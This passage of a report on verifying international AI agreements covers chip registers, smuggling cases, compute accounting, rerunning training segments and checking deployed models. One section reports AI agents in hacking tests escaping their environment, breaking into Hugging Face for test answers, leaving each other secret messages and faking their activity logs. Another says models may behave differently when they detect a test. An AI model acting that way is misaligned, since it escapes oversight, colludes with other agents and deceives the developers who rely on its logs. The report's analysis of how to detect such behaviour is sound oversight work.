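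*Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that such one-sided methods can reveal the broad outline of another state's investment in chips and power. A verifier needs the state's cooperation to learn anything more detailed.

### How a chip register would work

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, recommends relying more on tracking chips than on searching for data centres. Secret data centres may be hard to find, and developers may soon be able to train one model across many sites, but the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor.

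A register would follow each chip as the tuna commission's tags follow each fish. Koopmanschap and Barten propose tracking chips from the factory to a monitored building. Extended to a chip's whole life, the register could work like this:

1. Manufacture: the factory reports how many chips it finished and how many failed testing. Inspectors compare the total with the silicon and memory it used.
2. Serial number: the manufacturer gives each working chip a unique number and stores a secret digital key inside it, with which the chip can later prove its identity.
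3. Sale: the seller and the buyer both report the serial numbers. A chip stays on the seller's account until the buyer's report arrives.
4. Installation: the owner reports the building and the rack, and inspectors check that the chip is there.
5. Resale: the old and new owners both report the transfer. A lease needs an entry too, because it gives someone else the use of the chip while the owner stays the same.
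6. Failure: the owner reports a broken chip but remains responsible for it.
7. Destruction: an inspector identifies the chip, watches a machine shred it and closes its entry.

Resale and leasing are already a problem for the United States, which restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. ANI's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation which found that some Chinese-owned companies based in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to other companies in Southeast Asia. A register that recorded only the first sale would still list those chips under the American addresses.

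### Where a balanced account can hide chips

With a register in place, inspectors could try a mass balance for each country:

expected stock = opening stock + deliveries − resales abroad − chips destroyed

If they counted fewer chips than expected, some would be missing. But a cheat can also adjust the entries so that nothing appears to be missing. In this invented example, a country makes three false entries over several years:

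| | Declared | True |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 200,000 | 230,000 |
| Deliveries | +1,000,000 | +1,000,000 |
| Resales abroad | −100,000 | −85,000 |
| Chips destroyed | −50,000 | −45,000 |
| Final stock | 1,050,000 | 1,100,000 |

Inspectors could find exactly the 1,050,000 chips they expect and still miss another 50,000 in a building they don't know about. The hidden chips would be less than 5% of the true stock, but if they were H100s, they could complete a training run of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in about 35 days.

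The false resales are the easiest to catch, because 15,000 chips left one country's account without appearing in another's. Requiring inspectors to witness every destruction would deal with the 5,000 chips the country falsely declared scrapped. The opening stock is the hardest to verify, since the only outside check on it is old sales records, which may be incomplete.

A dishonest owner could also hide working chips by reporting them as broken. Suppose that 4% to 6% of chips normally fail each year. An owner of a million chips who lost 4% could report 6%, which is within the normal range, and keep 20,000 working chips off the record. Inspectors could require owners to hand over every dead chip, but they couldn't use a chip's key to identify it if it no longer switched on. They would have to rely on physical marks, which are easier to forge.

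Soviet whalers reported fin whales they had never killed, probably because their declared catch had to match the products in their holds. In its ozone reports, a country could subtract the raw material for illegal CFC-11 from its total by declaring it as feedstock, just as an owner could subtract a working chip by declaring it scrap.

### Dummy servers in a warehouse

American export controls have already led to attempts to defeat this kind of counting. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) summarises the largest case. Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 while falsely claiming to be their final user, and that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. Assuming $400,000 per eight-chip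 server, that would be about 10,000 chips in a few weeks, enough to fill a 10-megawatt data centre.

The manufacturer, Super Micro, audited the buyer that August, and its compliance team recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Prosecutors allege that the conspirators had already sent the real servers to China and filled the storage sites with thousands of replicas that did not work. The conspirators allegedly then changed the serial-number labels on some of the replicas and used them again for an inspection by the US Commerce Department. Surveillance cameras recorded the preparations.

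Willy Sun, a contractor and one of the three defendants, pleaded guilty in October 2026 (Freifeld, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, has pleaded not guilty, and the third man remains at large. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro or Nvidia.

A printed serial number is only another declaration by the owner. The auditors would probably have discovered the replicas at once if they had switched on a few servers of their own choosing and tested the chips inside.

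Other cases are smaller but still substantial. In October 2026 prosecutors charged a California business owner with smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China through third countries using false paperwork, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026). In Taiwan, prosecutors indicted nine people in August and alleged that 74 of 130 servers had entered China. Dent (2026) noted in *Taiwan reportedly indicted NVIDIA employees for exporting prohibited AI servers to China* that illegal exports apparently continued even though Washington had relaxed its restrictions.

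AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, conceded on 3 December that smugglers had got computers containing Nvidia chips into China, but denied that the company had knowingly diverted any. Nvidia was also investigating Megaspeed, a company that had blocked some attempts to inspect shipments. Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, but a seller without a right to inspect may be unable to find out whether its chips were smuggled.

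In November the Commerce Department announced that exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need licences unless the buyer had its headquarters in the United States. An American buyer could still pass chips on, so regulators also need to check after the sale.

Most of these figures are allegations, and they cover only the schemes that investigators found, so they can't show how many chips smugglers have moved in total. They also come from a system in which China doesn't have to tell the United States what arrives. Under a treaty register, China would have to report its imports and admit inspectors, which would make private smuggling harder. But a government that wanted to cheat could protect a hidden site far better than a few brokers could protect a rented warehouse.

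### Counting chips in person

Inspections are the simplest check and need no new technology. Scher and Thiergart describe inspectors who visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. MIRI adds that the inspectors could examine chips for tampering. Governments could start almost immediately if they agreed to admit inspectors.

Inspectors wouldn't have to test every chip. Suppose a building should hold 100,000 chips and 2% are replicas. If inspectors choose 200 at random and ask each to prove its identity with its key, the chance that they find at least one replica is

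1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ = 98%.

The inspectors must choose the sample themselves, and the owner must not have time to move real chips into the chosen racks. They should also visit several buildings at the same time, or the owner could truck the same chips from one to the next.

The main objection is that inspectors would learn too much. Details of a data centre's layout and equipment can be commercially valuable, and some data centres serve armies or intelligence agencies. Harack and colleagues treat this conflict between openness and security as the central political problem for some agreements. They assume that a treaty may have to cover even very sensitive uses of AI, because a military exemption would leave an obvious place to cheat.

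Counting chips is less intrusive than finding out what they compute. A camera at the loading door can record chips leaving without filming any screens, and a government could keep military work in separate buildings with stricter rules for visitors. But the number of chips in a military data centre may itself be secret, and counting them would reveal it to inspectors.

### Location checks built into chips

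A chip could also help to prove where it is without a visit. A computer at a known place, sometimes called a landmark, sends the chip a random number over the internet. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the time taken sets a maximum distance:

distance ≤ 300 km × (delay in milliseconds ÷ 2)

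If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, it must be within 600 kilometres of that server, because no signal travels faster than light. A chip in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, would need at least 30 milliseconds. Its owner could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but couldn't make it seem closer. Signals in real networks travel slower than light in a vacuum, so the check usually gives only a rough region. It could distinguish Singapore from Beijing, but perhaps not from a nearby town in Malaysia.

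The method depends on keeping the key secret, because anyone who extracted it could put it in another computer near the landmark, which would respond while the chip ran elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that chips needed better protection against this, and in March 2026 MIRI still judged current security too weak to stop a well-resourced attacker. The method may therefore work against smugglers sooner than against governments.

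*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a Heritage Foundation commentary, reports that engineers have demonstrated delay-based checks on H100s. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require some way of tracking advanced chips. A House committee approved it in March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). In November it was one of three chip bills senators were considering for the annual defence bill.

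The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to reporters' questions.

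The bill as drafted would accept inspections, signals from the chips or attestations by companies. An attestation is a company's own declaration, so a company that chose to attest would give the government little independent evidence.

Opponents also object on security grounds. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that compulsory location checks could give attackers a new way into the systems that use the chips. The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies that the checks would protect privacy and not enable government surveillance.

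The supporters have the better case on privacy, at least for a simple delay check. It reveals a chip's rough location and nothing about its work, which is much less than an inspector would see. The security objection is stronger, because one flaw in a compulsory feature could affect millions of chips. Engineers could reduce this risk by building a device that only answers location requests and cannot control the chip, but foreign buyers would still have to trust its designer.

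If a chip didn't respond to a location check, inspectors wouldn't know why, just as they often can't tell why a fishing boat has stopped broadcasting its position. The chip may be broken or in a secure building with no internet connection, or someone may have moved it. Inspectors would need the right to visit and find out, so location checks would reduce the number of visits but not eliminate them.

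### Chips that a register would miss

Millions of chips already exist, and a new register would have to start with their owners' declarations. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if the register captured every new chip, verifiers would only have to search for hidden ones that predated it. That search would still be urgent, because hidden chips could become more useful even as they wear out and fall behind newer ones. If algorithms keep improving about threefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, the same chips could do work after two years that once required nine times as many.

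An owner could also spread hidden chips across many buildings. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with about 5,000 chips each could carry out a large training run together. Harack and colleagues assume that such distributed training will become nearly as efficient as training in one place, and conclude that rules must cover small data centres too. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) expects verifiers to know about the large clusters but possibly not about small secret ones. Ten sites of 5,000 chips could hold the 50,000 missing from the invented account above, and each would be too small for satellites to detect reliably.

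Factories outside the register are a more manageable problem for now. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for frontier chips infeasible because the plant would have to be so large and complex. A known factory in a country that refused to join, however, could openly supply chips to anyone. Members could withhold manufacturing equipment from that country, but they couldn't count the chips it made with the machines it already had.

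The register would also need a definition of an AI chip. MIRI considers most ordinary processors and gaming cards too weak to need monitoring today, but governments will have to revise the definition as algorithms improve. Each revision would add chips that people had bought, resold and thrown away for years without reporting it.

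## How could an inspector check what a data centre has trained?

Even if inspectors found every chip, they would still have to work out what the chips had computed. The same chips can do training and inference, so an owner could record a forbidden training run as inference, and counting the chips would not reveal it. Soviet whalers similarly recorded blue whales as fin whales.

Depending on the agreement, an owner might have to prove one or more of these claims:

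- No training run has exceeded a limit.
- A declared run matches its record, so the stated code, data and amount of computing really did produce the stated model.
- The chips have only run finished models and have trained nothing.

### What a draft treaty would require

Researchers at MIRI have written a full treaty text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, that relies on all three claims. It sets these limits:

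| Computation | Rule | Time needed on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Training up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | Up to 7 days |
| Training from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring | 7 days to 2 years |
| Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | More than 2 years |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned | More than 73 days |

The limit on further training is lower because powerful models already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had released many of them for anyone to download. A treaty couldn't take back the downloaded copies, but its members could try to prevent large improvements to them.

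A developer seeking approval would have to show inspectors all the training code and data. Inspectors from both the United States and China would attend in person, and either country's inspectors could veto the training. They would allow only techniques on an approved list and could not take any data away. If nobody could establish what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off. This is much stricter than the ozone treaty, which lets a government report zero production without proving it. This veto would let each country obstruct the other's legitimate projects.

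### Limiting the connections between chips

Training a large model usually takes many chips that keep exchanging data. Each group of chips works through part of the training text and calculates how to adjust every parameter, and then the groups combine their results. For a model with 500 billion parameters, at two bytes each, one exchange means sending about a terabyte. Inference needs far less traffic into and out of each group, because that traffic is mostly text. A group that wrote 100,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes each, would send only about 400 kilobytes a second.

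Inspectors could therefore give each group a slow outside connection. If it carried 10 million bits a second, the text would get through easily, but one exchange of training results would take

(8 × 10¹² bits) ÷ (10⁷ bits a second) = 800,000 seconds, or about nine days.

A large training run needs many thousands of exchanges.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of groups of 128 chips with fast connections only inside each group. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that this would probably need only minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors would need physical access to install and guard the connections, but they wouldn't have to see any code, so the method protects secrets well. The operator would bear much of the cost. Loading a new one-terabyte model would take nine days, unless staff brought it in on a drive under supervision, and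 a service that produced video would need a faster connection.

Slow connections don't rule out training. A group of 128 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP a second, could do 10²³ FLOP of further training in about 23 days without sending any data outside the group. Smaller groups would take longer, but they would also be less able to run the largest models. Developers may also find ways to train with fewer data exchanges, which is why the MIRI draft would restrict research on training across separate sites.

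### Measuring electric current and network traffic

The electric current a chip draws changes with its work, and an inspector can measure that current without seeing the data. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a loop of wire around a power cable to record 23.4 hours of idling, inference and training. A program learned what idling and inference looked like and flagged anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of training, including training under five different disguises. When the chips alternated between declared inference and hidden training, the program caught all 188 episodes of training, typically within about three seconds.

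The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, separate monitors on 10,000 chips would raise more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could reduce the number by ignoring isolated alarms, since a large training run should set off thousands of monitors at once.

A more serious problem is that the program must learn from a sample containing only permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors record the sample, the program learns to treat training as normal and may never raise an alarm. Inspectors would have to choose the sample work themselves and make sure nothing else was running. Scher and Thiergart expected that identifying a state's computations from power use alone would be difficult. Kimpson's results are encouraging, but a government could look for a disguise other than the five tested.

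Network taps, which record some of the data passing between chips or servers, would give more detailed evidence. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring the owner to reproduce the recorded values by running the declared work again. If the owner had declared inference but the chips had been exchanging training results, the values wouldn't match.

A tap between servers misses whatever happens inside each server. The owner also needs to know that the tap won't leak secrets, and the inspector needs to know that the owner hasn't altered it. Taps would be more expensive than current sensors, because a large data centre has many cables and carries far too much traffic to store in full. They are also further from being ready to use, since engineers would still have to develop versions that could withstand tampering by a state.

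### Rerunning random parts of a training run

To check that a declared run matches its record, an inspector can repeat parts of it. The procedure might work like this:

1. Before the run, the owner declares the code and data. The two sides jointly generate the random numbers that determine the model's initial parameters and the order of the data.
2. Every ten minutes, the owner's computers save a copy of the model and calculate its fingerprint. This is a short code that would change if anyone altered the copy, but that doesn't reveal what the copy contains. The owner keeps the copy and immediately sends the inspector the fingerprint.
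3. After the run, the inspector chooses some of the ten-minute segments at random.
4. A computer that both sides trust loads the copy from the start of each chosen segment, repeats the declared work and compares the result with the next saved copy. It allows for small differences, because chips don't always round numbers in the same way.

The fingerprints would expose the kind of editing that Soviet whaling officials did. If the crews had sent a fingerprint of every "whale passport" to Norway on the day of the kill, inspectors who later checked the passports would have noticed any that officials had changed. But a crew could still have written a false passport at the start, or none at all.

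Rerunning is meant to catch records that were false from the start. Baker and colleagues say this requires that the declared work produces the claimed result and that there is no practical way to produce a convincing record without doing that work. Random initial parameters help because they stop an owner from secretly training a model first and then presenting it as the starting point of a small, legal run.

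The inspector doesn't need to repeat the whole run. If 1% of the segments are false, the chance that 300 random checks find at least one is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 95%.

The run of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP described at the start of this report would take 87 days and produce about 12,500 ten-minute segments. Repeating 300 of them would take 2.4% of the original computation, or about six weeks on 1,000 H100s. The owner would also have to store the saved copies, whose parameters alone would fill about 12,500 terabytes at one terabyte per copy.

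Whether 95% is good enough depends on how much work a cheat could hide in the false segments. In a run this large, 1% is 6 × 10²³ FLOP, six times the MIRI draft's limit on further training. An owner could hide 10²³ FLOP by falsifying only 0.17% of the segments, and 300 checks would have only about a 40% chance of catching this. Inspectors would need about 1,800 checks, or 14% of the run, to raise that chance to 95%. Low limits therefore take many more checks to verify in large data centres.

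Random checks are also likely to miss a single crucial lie. Baker and colleagues describe a "gluing" attack, in which an owner joins parts of different training runs and presents them as one. If only one of the 12,500 segments contains a false join, 300 checks have a 2.4% chance of finding it. It would work better to run a test that takes little compute on every segment, such as a search for sudden jumps in the model's parameters.

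An accurate record can also fail to show where a model's abilities came from. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) lists an open problem in which an owner uses training data to bring in the results of computing done elsewhere. For example, a large forbidden model could write the text used to train a smaller, declared model. Every segment would pass the test, even though much of the computing behind the smaller model took place somewhere else.

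### Work that never entered the log

The 95% figure applies only to segments in the log, because inspectors can't choose a segment that nobody recorded. If an owner trains a second model on the same chips and leaves it out of the log, all 300 checks can still pass.

Inspectors can look for missing work by comparing the log with what the chips could have done:

unexplained computing = capacity of the chips − verified work

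Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. A data centre with 10,000 H100s can do about 10²⁵ useful FLOP in 30 days. If inspectors verify 95% of that, 5 × 10²³ FLOP is left unexplained, and two months of this would be enough for a training run at the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. The accounts would therefore have to be very accurate, and inspectors would have to add up the unexplained compute over many months.

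Even honest accounts are unlikely to match so closely. An H100's rated speed is 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, more than twice the useful speed assumed here, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. They also repeat some calculations during training to save memory. In an example from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an owner declares a run of 10²⁵ FLOP although the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. An owner hiding a training run could blame the extra computation on the same causes. Inspectors could check this explanation by rerunning a sample of the declared training on identical chips and measuring how much computation it took.

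The report rated this kind of accounting as moderately feasible within a year. The accounting would cover only chips that inspectors knew about, so they would have to search for undeclared hardware separately.

### Checking without learning secrets

To rerun a segment, a computer needs the model, the code and the data. These may be a company's or a military's most valuable secrets, so the owner won't want to load them onto a rival's machine. But the inspector can't rely on the owner's machine, because it could display the expected answer without rerunning the segment.

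One solution is a data centre that both sides trust. They would examine its hardware and software together, and the owner would load an encrypted copy of the segment to be checked. Only an answer in an agreed form, such as "match" or "no match", would leave the building. This could protect secrets better than any visit by a human inspector, but Scher and Thiergart call such a facility "a tall order". Each side would have to be sure that the other hadn't hidden a flaw in the chips or the building.

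Harack and colleagues propose combining such a facility with simple verification devices in ordinary data centres. They concluded in 2025 that governments could not yet verify that data centres follow rules on what they compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. The cost would include building the shared facility and installing devices in every data centre the agreement covered.

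Another approach is to put a secure processor beside each AI chip, in an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor would issue receipts for the chip's work, and other processors would combine them into a general statement, for example that no run had exceeded a limit. The inspector would see the statement but not the work. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips. That time has passed. The MIRI draft, written a year after their estimate, reported no significant progress on such controls for chips and gave an estimate of another two to five years for well-protected versions.

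Until then, inspectors could read sensitive code and data in a supervised room and take away only what they remembered. This needs little new technology, but an expert inspector could remember a valuable training method. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that an AI agent might eventually read the material instead and report only its conclusion. Both sides would then have to trust the agent, which could be as hard as trusting the shared data centre.

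Military sites are the hardest to check. The MIRI draft would give foreign inspectors less access to them and use more automated checks instead. The most sensitive sites would therefore depend most on the least developed part of the system.

### Why a FLOP limit wears out

A FLOP limit is practical because inspectors can use the number of chips and the time available to estimate the most training a data centre could have done. There is no agreement on where to set the limit. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes one that would ban training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 25 times the limit in the MIRI draft. The MIRI researchers chose a low limit because, they say, nobody knows how much training would make a model dangerous.

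Any fixed compute limit also becomes less effective as algorithms improve, much as the blue whale unit failed to protect one species after another. If algorithms keep becoming three times as efficient each year, then after three years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could produce a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start. To keep the limit on capability the same, governments would have to cut the compute limit to about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP, which 16 H100s could reach in less than a month.

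Training efficiency can also improve suddenly. The MIRI draft cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computing needed by a factor of 7.2. The draft would therefore also restrict research into more efficient training. This would be far more intrusive than counting FLOP, because inspectors would have to monitor people and their research as well as machines.

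A limit can also miss work that moves to a later stage of training. Developers begin with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and then use reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that laws assumed larger pretraining runs were the path to better models, while companies were turning to other methods. The warning was justified, since reinforcement learning now accounts for some large gains. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest figures show that pretraining is still improving, so the signs Caputo saw that it was reaching its limit now look wrong.

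The MIRI draft deals with part of this problem by counting reinforcement learning as training. However, during reinforcement learning the model attempts tasks, and those attempts are inference, so a data centre doing this can look much like one serving customers. A training limit also doesn't cover the computing that a finished model uses when it reasons for longer about a hard problem.

### A limit based on how well a model predicts text

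In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure of the model itself. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. If it gives the n tokens that actually appear in a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = 1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n).

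If a model gives four successive tokens the probabilities ½, ¼, ¼ and ⅛, the product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4, the same as if it had given each token a probability of ¼. Better models have lower perplexity. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

A perplexity limit would still apply to a model that used better methods to reach it with a tenth of the computing. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who thought perplexity was a better guide than compute alone for this reason. However, Pachocki acknowledged that publishing perplexity figures gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's progress.

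On 30 November OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

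Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed shared measures but objected to basing a limit on loss, because loss does not account for reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a broad measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. A loss limit would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

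Kaplan's other objections concern how companies would respond. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that a developer could, at almost no cost, change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. Rerunning the training wouldn't expose this, because the log would be accurate and the inspector would get the same misleading loss.

A limit on pretraining could also push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

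These are strong objections to using loss alone, and OpenAI itself had suggested combining it with other measurements. Kaplan would also measure a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. All three require testing a finished model, which has its own problems.

Another disadvantage of perplexity for a treaty between rivals is that inspectors would need the model to measure it. With FLOP, they could use a suspected secret project's chips and electricity to estimate how many it might have used.

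## What can be checked after an AI model is put to use?

An inspector who wants to test a finished model first needs a way to reach it. Anyone with a credit card can question a model offered to the public, and anyone with enough storage can keep a copy of one whose files the developer has released. A model that a company uses only on its own computers is out of reach unless the company lets the inspector in. An agreement could set the same four requirements for all three, but the checks would differ:

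| Requirement | Public service | Internal use only | Downloadable files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior testing | Before launch | Before the first internal task | Before release, with the safeguards removed |
| Declared version | Compare its answers with the declared model's | Examine the files on the company's computers | Compare the file with the declared one |
| Working safeguards | Buy access and try forbidden requests | Test on site | Nobody can guarantee them after release |
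| Incident reports | From the company, customers and victims | Mostly from the company and its staff | Mostly from victims and researchers |

### Buying answers from a public service

Companies sell access to their models through an API, which lets a customer's program send questions and receive answers. An inspector could open an ordinary account and test the safeguards without the provider knowing. It is harder to tell whether the model that answers is the one the company declared, because the inspector would see only text.

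Some sellers do cheat. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that claim to offer well-known models, often in countries where the developers don't sell them. They found 17 of these services used in 187 academic papers, then bought access to eight models from each of three resellers without telling the resellers about the audit.

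The main test sends chosen questions to a service, converts the answers into numbers and finds the known model whose answers are closest. In 11 of the 24 cases, the closest match was not the model being sold. Two resellers sold a "GPT-5" that most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small model that anyone can download. But in four of those 11 cases, the match was a newer or larger model from the same developer. A reseller trying to save money would be unlikely to choose such a model, so some of the mismatches may be errors in the test.

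A service can also pass the test without being equivalent to the original. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the right model, yet they answered about 37% of the questions in a medical exam correctly, compared with 84% for Google's own service. The researchers could not establish why.

Zhang and colleagues measured the test's error rates by building six services of their own, three honest and three that secretly served a different model, and sending each one 100 questions. The test wrongly flagged the honest services 3% of the time and missed the substitutions 5% of the time. A second test, which checks whether two batches of answers could have come from the same model, used 600 further requests. It wrongly flagged honest services 4.7% of the time and missed substitutions 18.7% of the time.

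An inspector who ran even the better test on ten honest services every week would get about 16 false alarms a year. The rates also come from only six services, and the dishonest ones made no effort to evade the tests.

In that study, the developers' own services supplied the correct answers for comparison. An inspector who suspected the developer and used the same method would be comparing the service with itself. Inspectors would need a trusted copy of the declared model, or answers they had recorded when they tested it. Biologists testing whale meat had the same difficulty because they lacked access to governments' DNA registers. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) proposes a trusted auditor who holds secret material for identifying the model but examines only what ordinary users can see.

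Inspectors should also buy access to the model directly from the developer. Buying through a reseller would hide their identity, but the reseller might have substituted a different model. Buying directly could be awkward for Chinese inspectors, because OpenAI doesn't offer its API in China, so they would have to open accounts elsewhere.

### Why whale meat is easier to test

A second laboratory can repeat a DNA test on whale meat months after the sale because the DNA stays the same, but an AI provider can change its model between one question and the next. Passing a check in March is therefore no evidence that the provider is still running the declared model in April. If the March check fails, the provider can restore the declared model before anyone repeats the check. It could also deny that the suspicious answers came from its service, unless the agreement required it to sign each answer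 digitally.

A provider could also try to recognise the inspector's questions. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes sellers who answer known test questions with the right model, or who mix answers from two models at random. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) offers a partial defence. Its test works with ordinary questions and needs to ask each one only once, so an inspector looks much like any other customer.

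Mixing is harder to defeat. If a service gives the undeclared model's answer to one request in 1,000, the chance that 100 questions receive even one such answer is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 10%,

and a single answer would rarely be enough to identify a model. A provider could also reserve the undeclared model for particular customers, such as an army, and inspectors with ordinary accounts would never encounter it.

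Even when the provider is honest, a model may behave differently during an inspection. Researchers have found that some models can distinguish tests from real use, and a model might refuse a dangerous request that looks like a test but comply when the request looks real. This is a bigger problem for judging a model's safeguards than for identifying the model. Inspectors can reduce it by imitating real customers, though they can't be sure they have removed every sign of a test.

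Testing done before a model's release has to be checked from documents. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, claimed OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments by launching a coding model that the company rated a high cybersecurity risk. California law had made those commitments binding. This is only an allegation, but outsiders could make it because they knew both the commitments and the rating.

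### Models used only inside the company

When only the developer uses a model, its answers are not sold, so inspectors cannot sample them on the market. Yet rules like Anthropic's 14-day wait apply to these models.

Inspectors can start with the company's records. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes disclosures about a model's capabilities, its uses, its safety measures and how the company governs it. To check a waiting period, an inspector would want a fingerprint of the finished model's file, taken on the day training ended, and a log of every later use. If the log showed no use for two weeks while the chips assigned to the model were busy, the company would have to explain what the chips were running.

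Such logs can be false even if the company is honest. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. AI agents running on those models escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to find the answers to the test. According to a METR investigation cited by Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the board where the messages were posted, and 700 joined the attack. Soviet crews kept true records for their superiors, but AI models may give false records even to their developer. Both the developer and an inspector would therefore need logs that the models can't alter.

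Inspectors could check the records by interviewing staff, for example by asking several engineers separately when they first used a model and what for. A company can edit a log more easily than it can get 50 people to remember the same false dates, although Soviet officers did coach their crews on what to say about the catch. Interviews work better if the law protects people who tell the truth. California's whistleblower protections leave out contractors, whom legislators removed from the bill, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments also narrowed eligibility.

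An inspector with access to the site could compare the files on the company's computers with the declared model and question the model directly. Evaluators who work inside a company might also notice a project that nobody had told them to look for.

Current law requires much less. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats it as an open question whether the EU's AI Act covers models that a company uses only internally. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are due every three months "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses, according to *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, a page from the state's emergency office, Cal OES. Charnock and colleagues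 list New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice as other sources of private periodic reports.

These reports are declarations. An earlier version of the California bill would have made the risk assessments public, but legislators replaced that provision with confidential summaries. Outsiders therefore can't compare the summaries with other evidence, and a foreign government would learn nothing from them.

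### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish a model's parameters, or weights, so that anyone can run the "open-weight" model on their own computers. The comparison with whale meat fits these models best, because a downloaded copy doesn't change, laboratories anywhere can test it, and its fingerprint shows whether it is exactly the file the developer declared.

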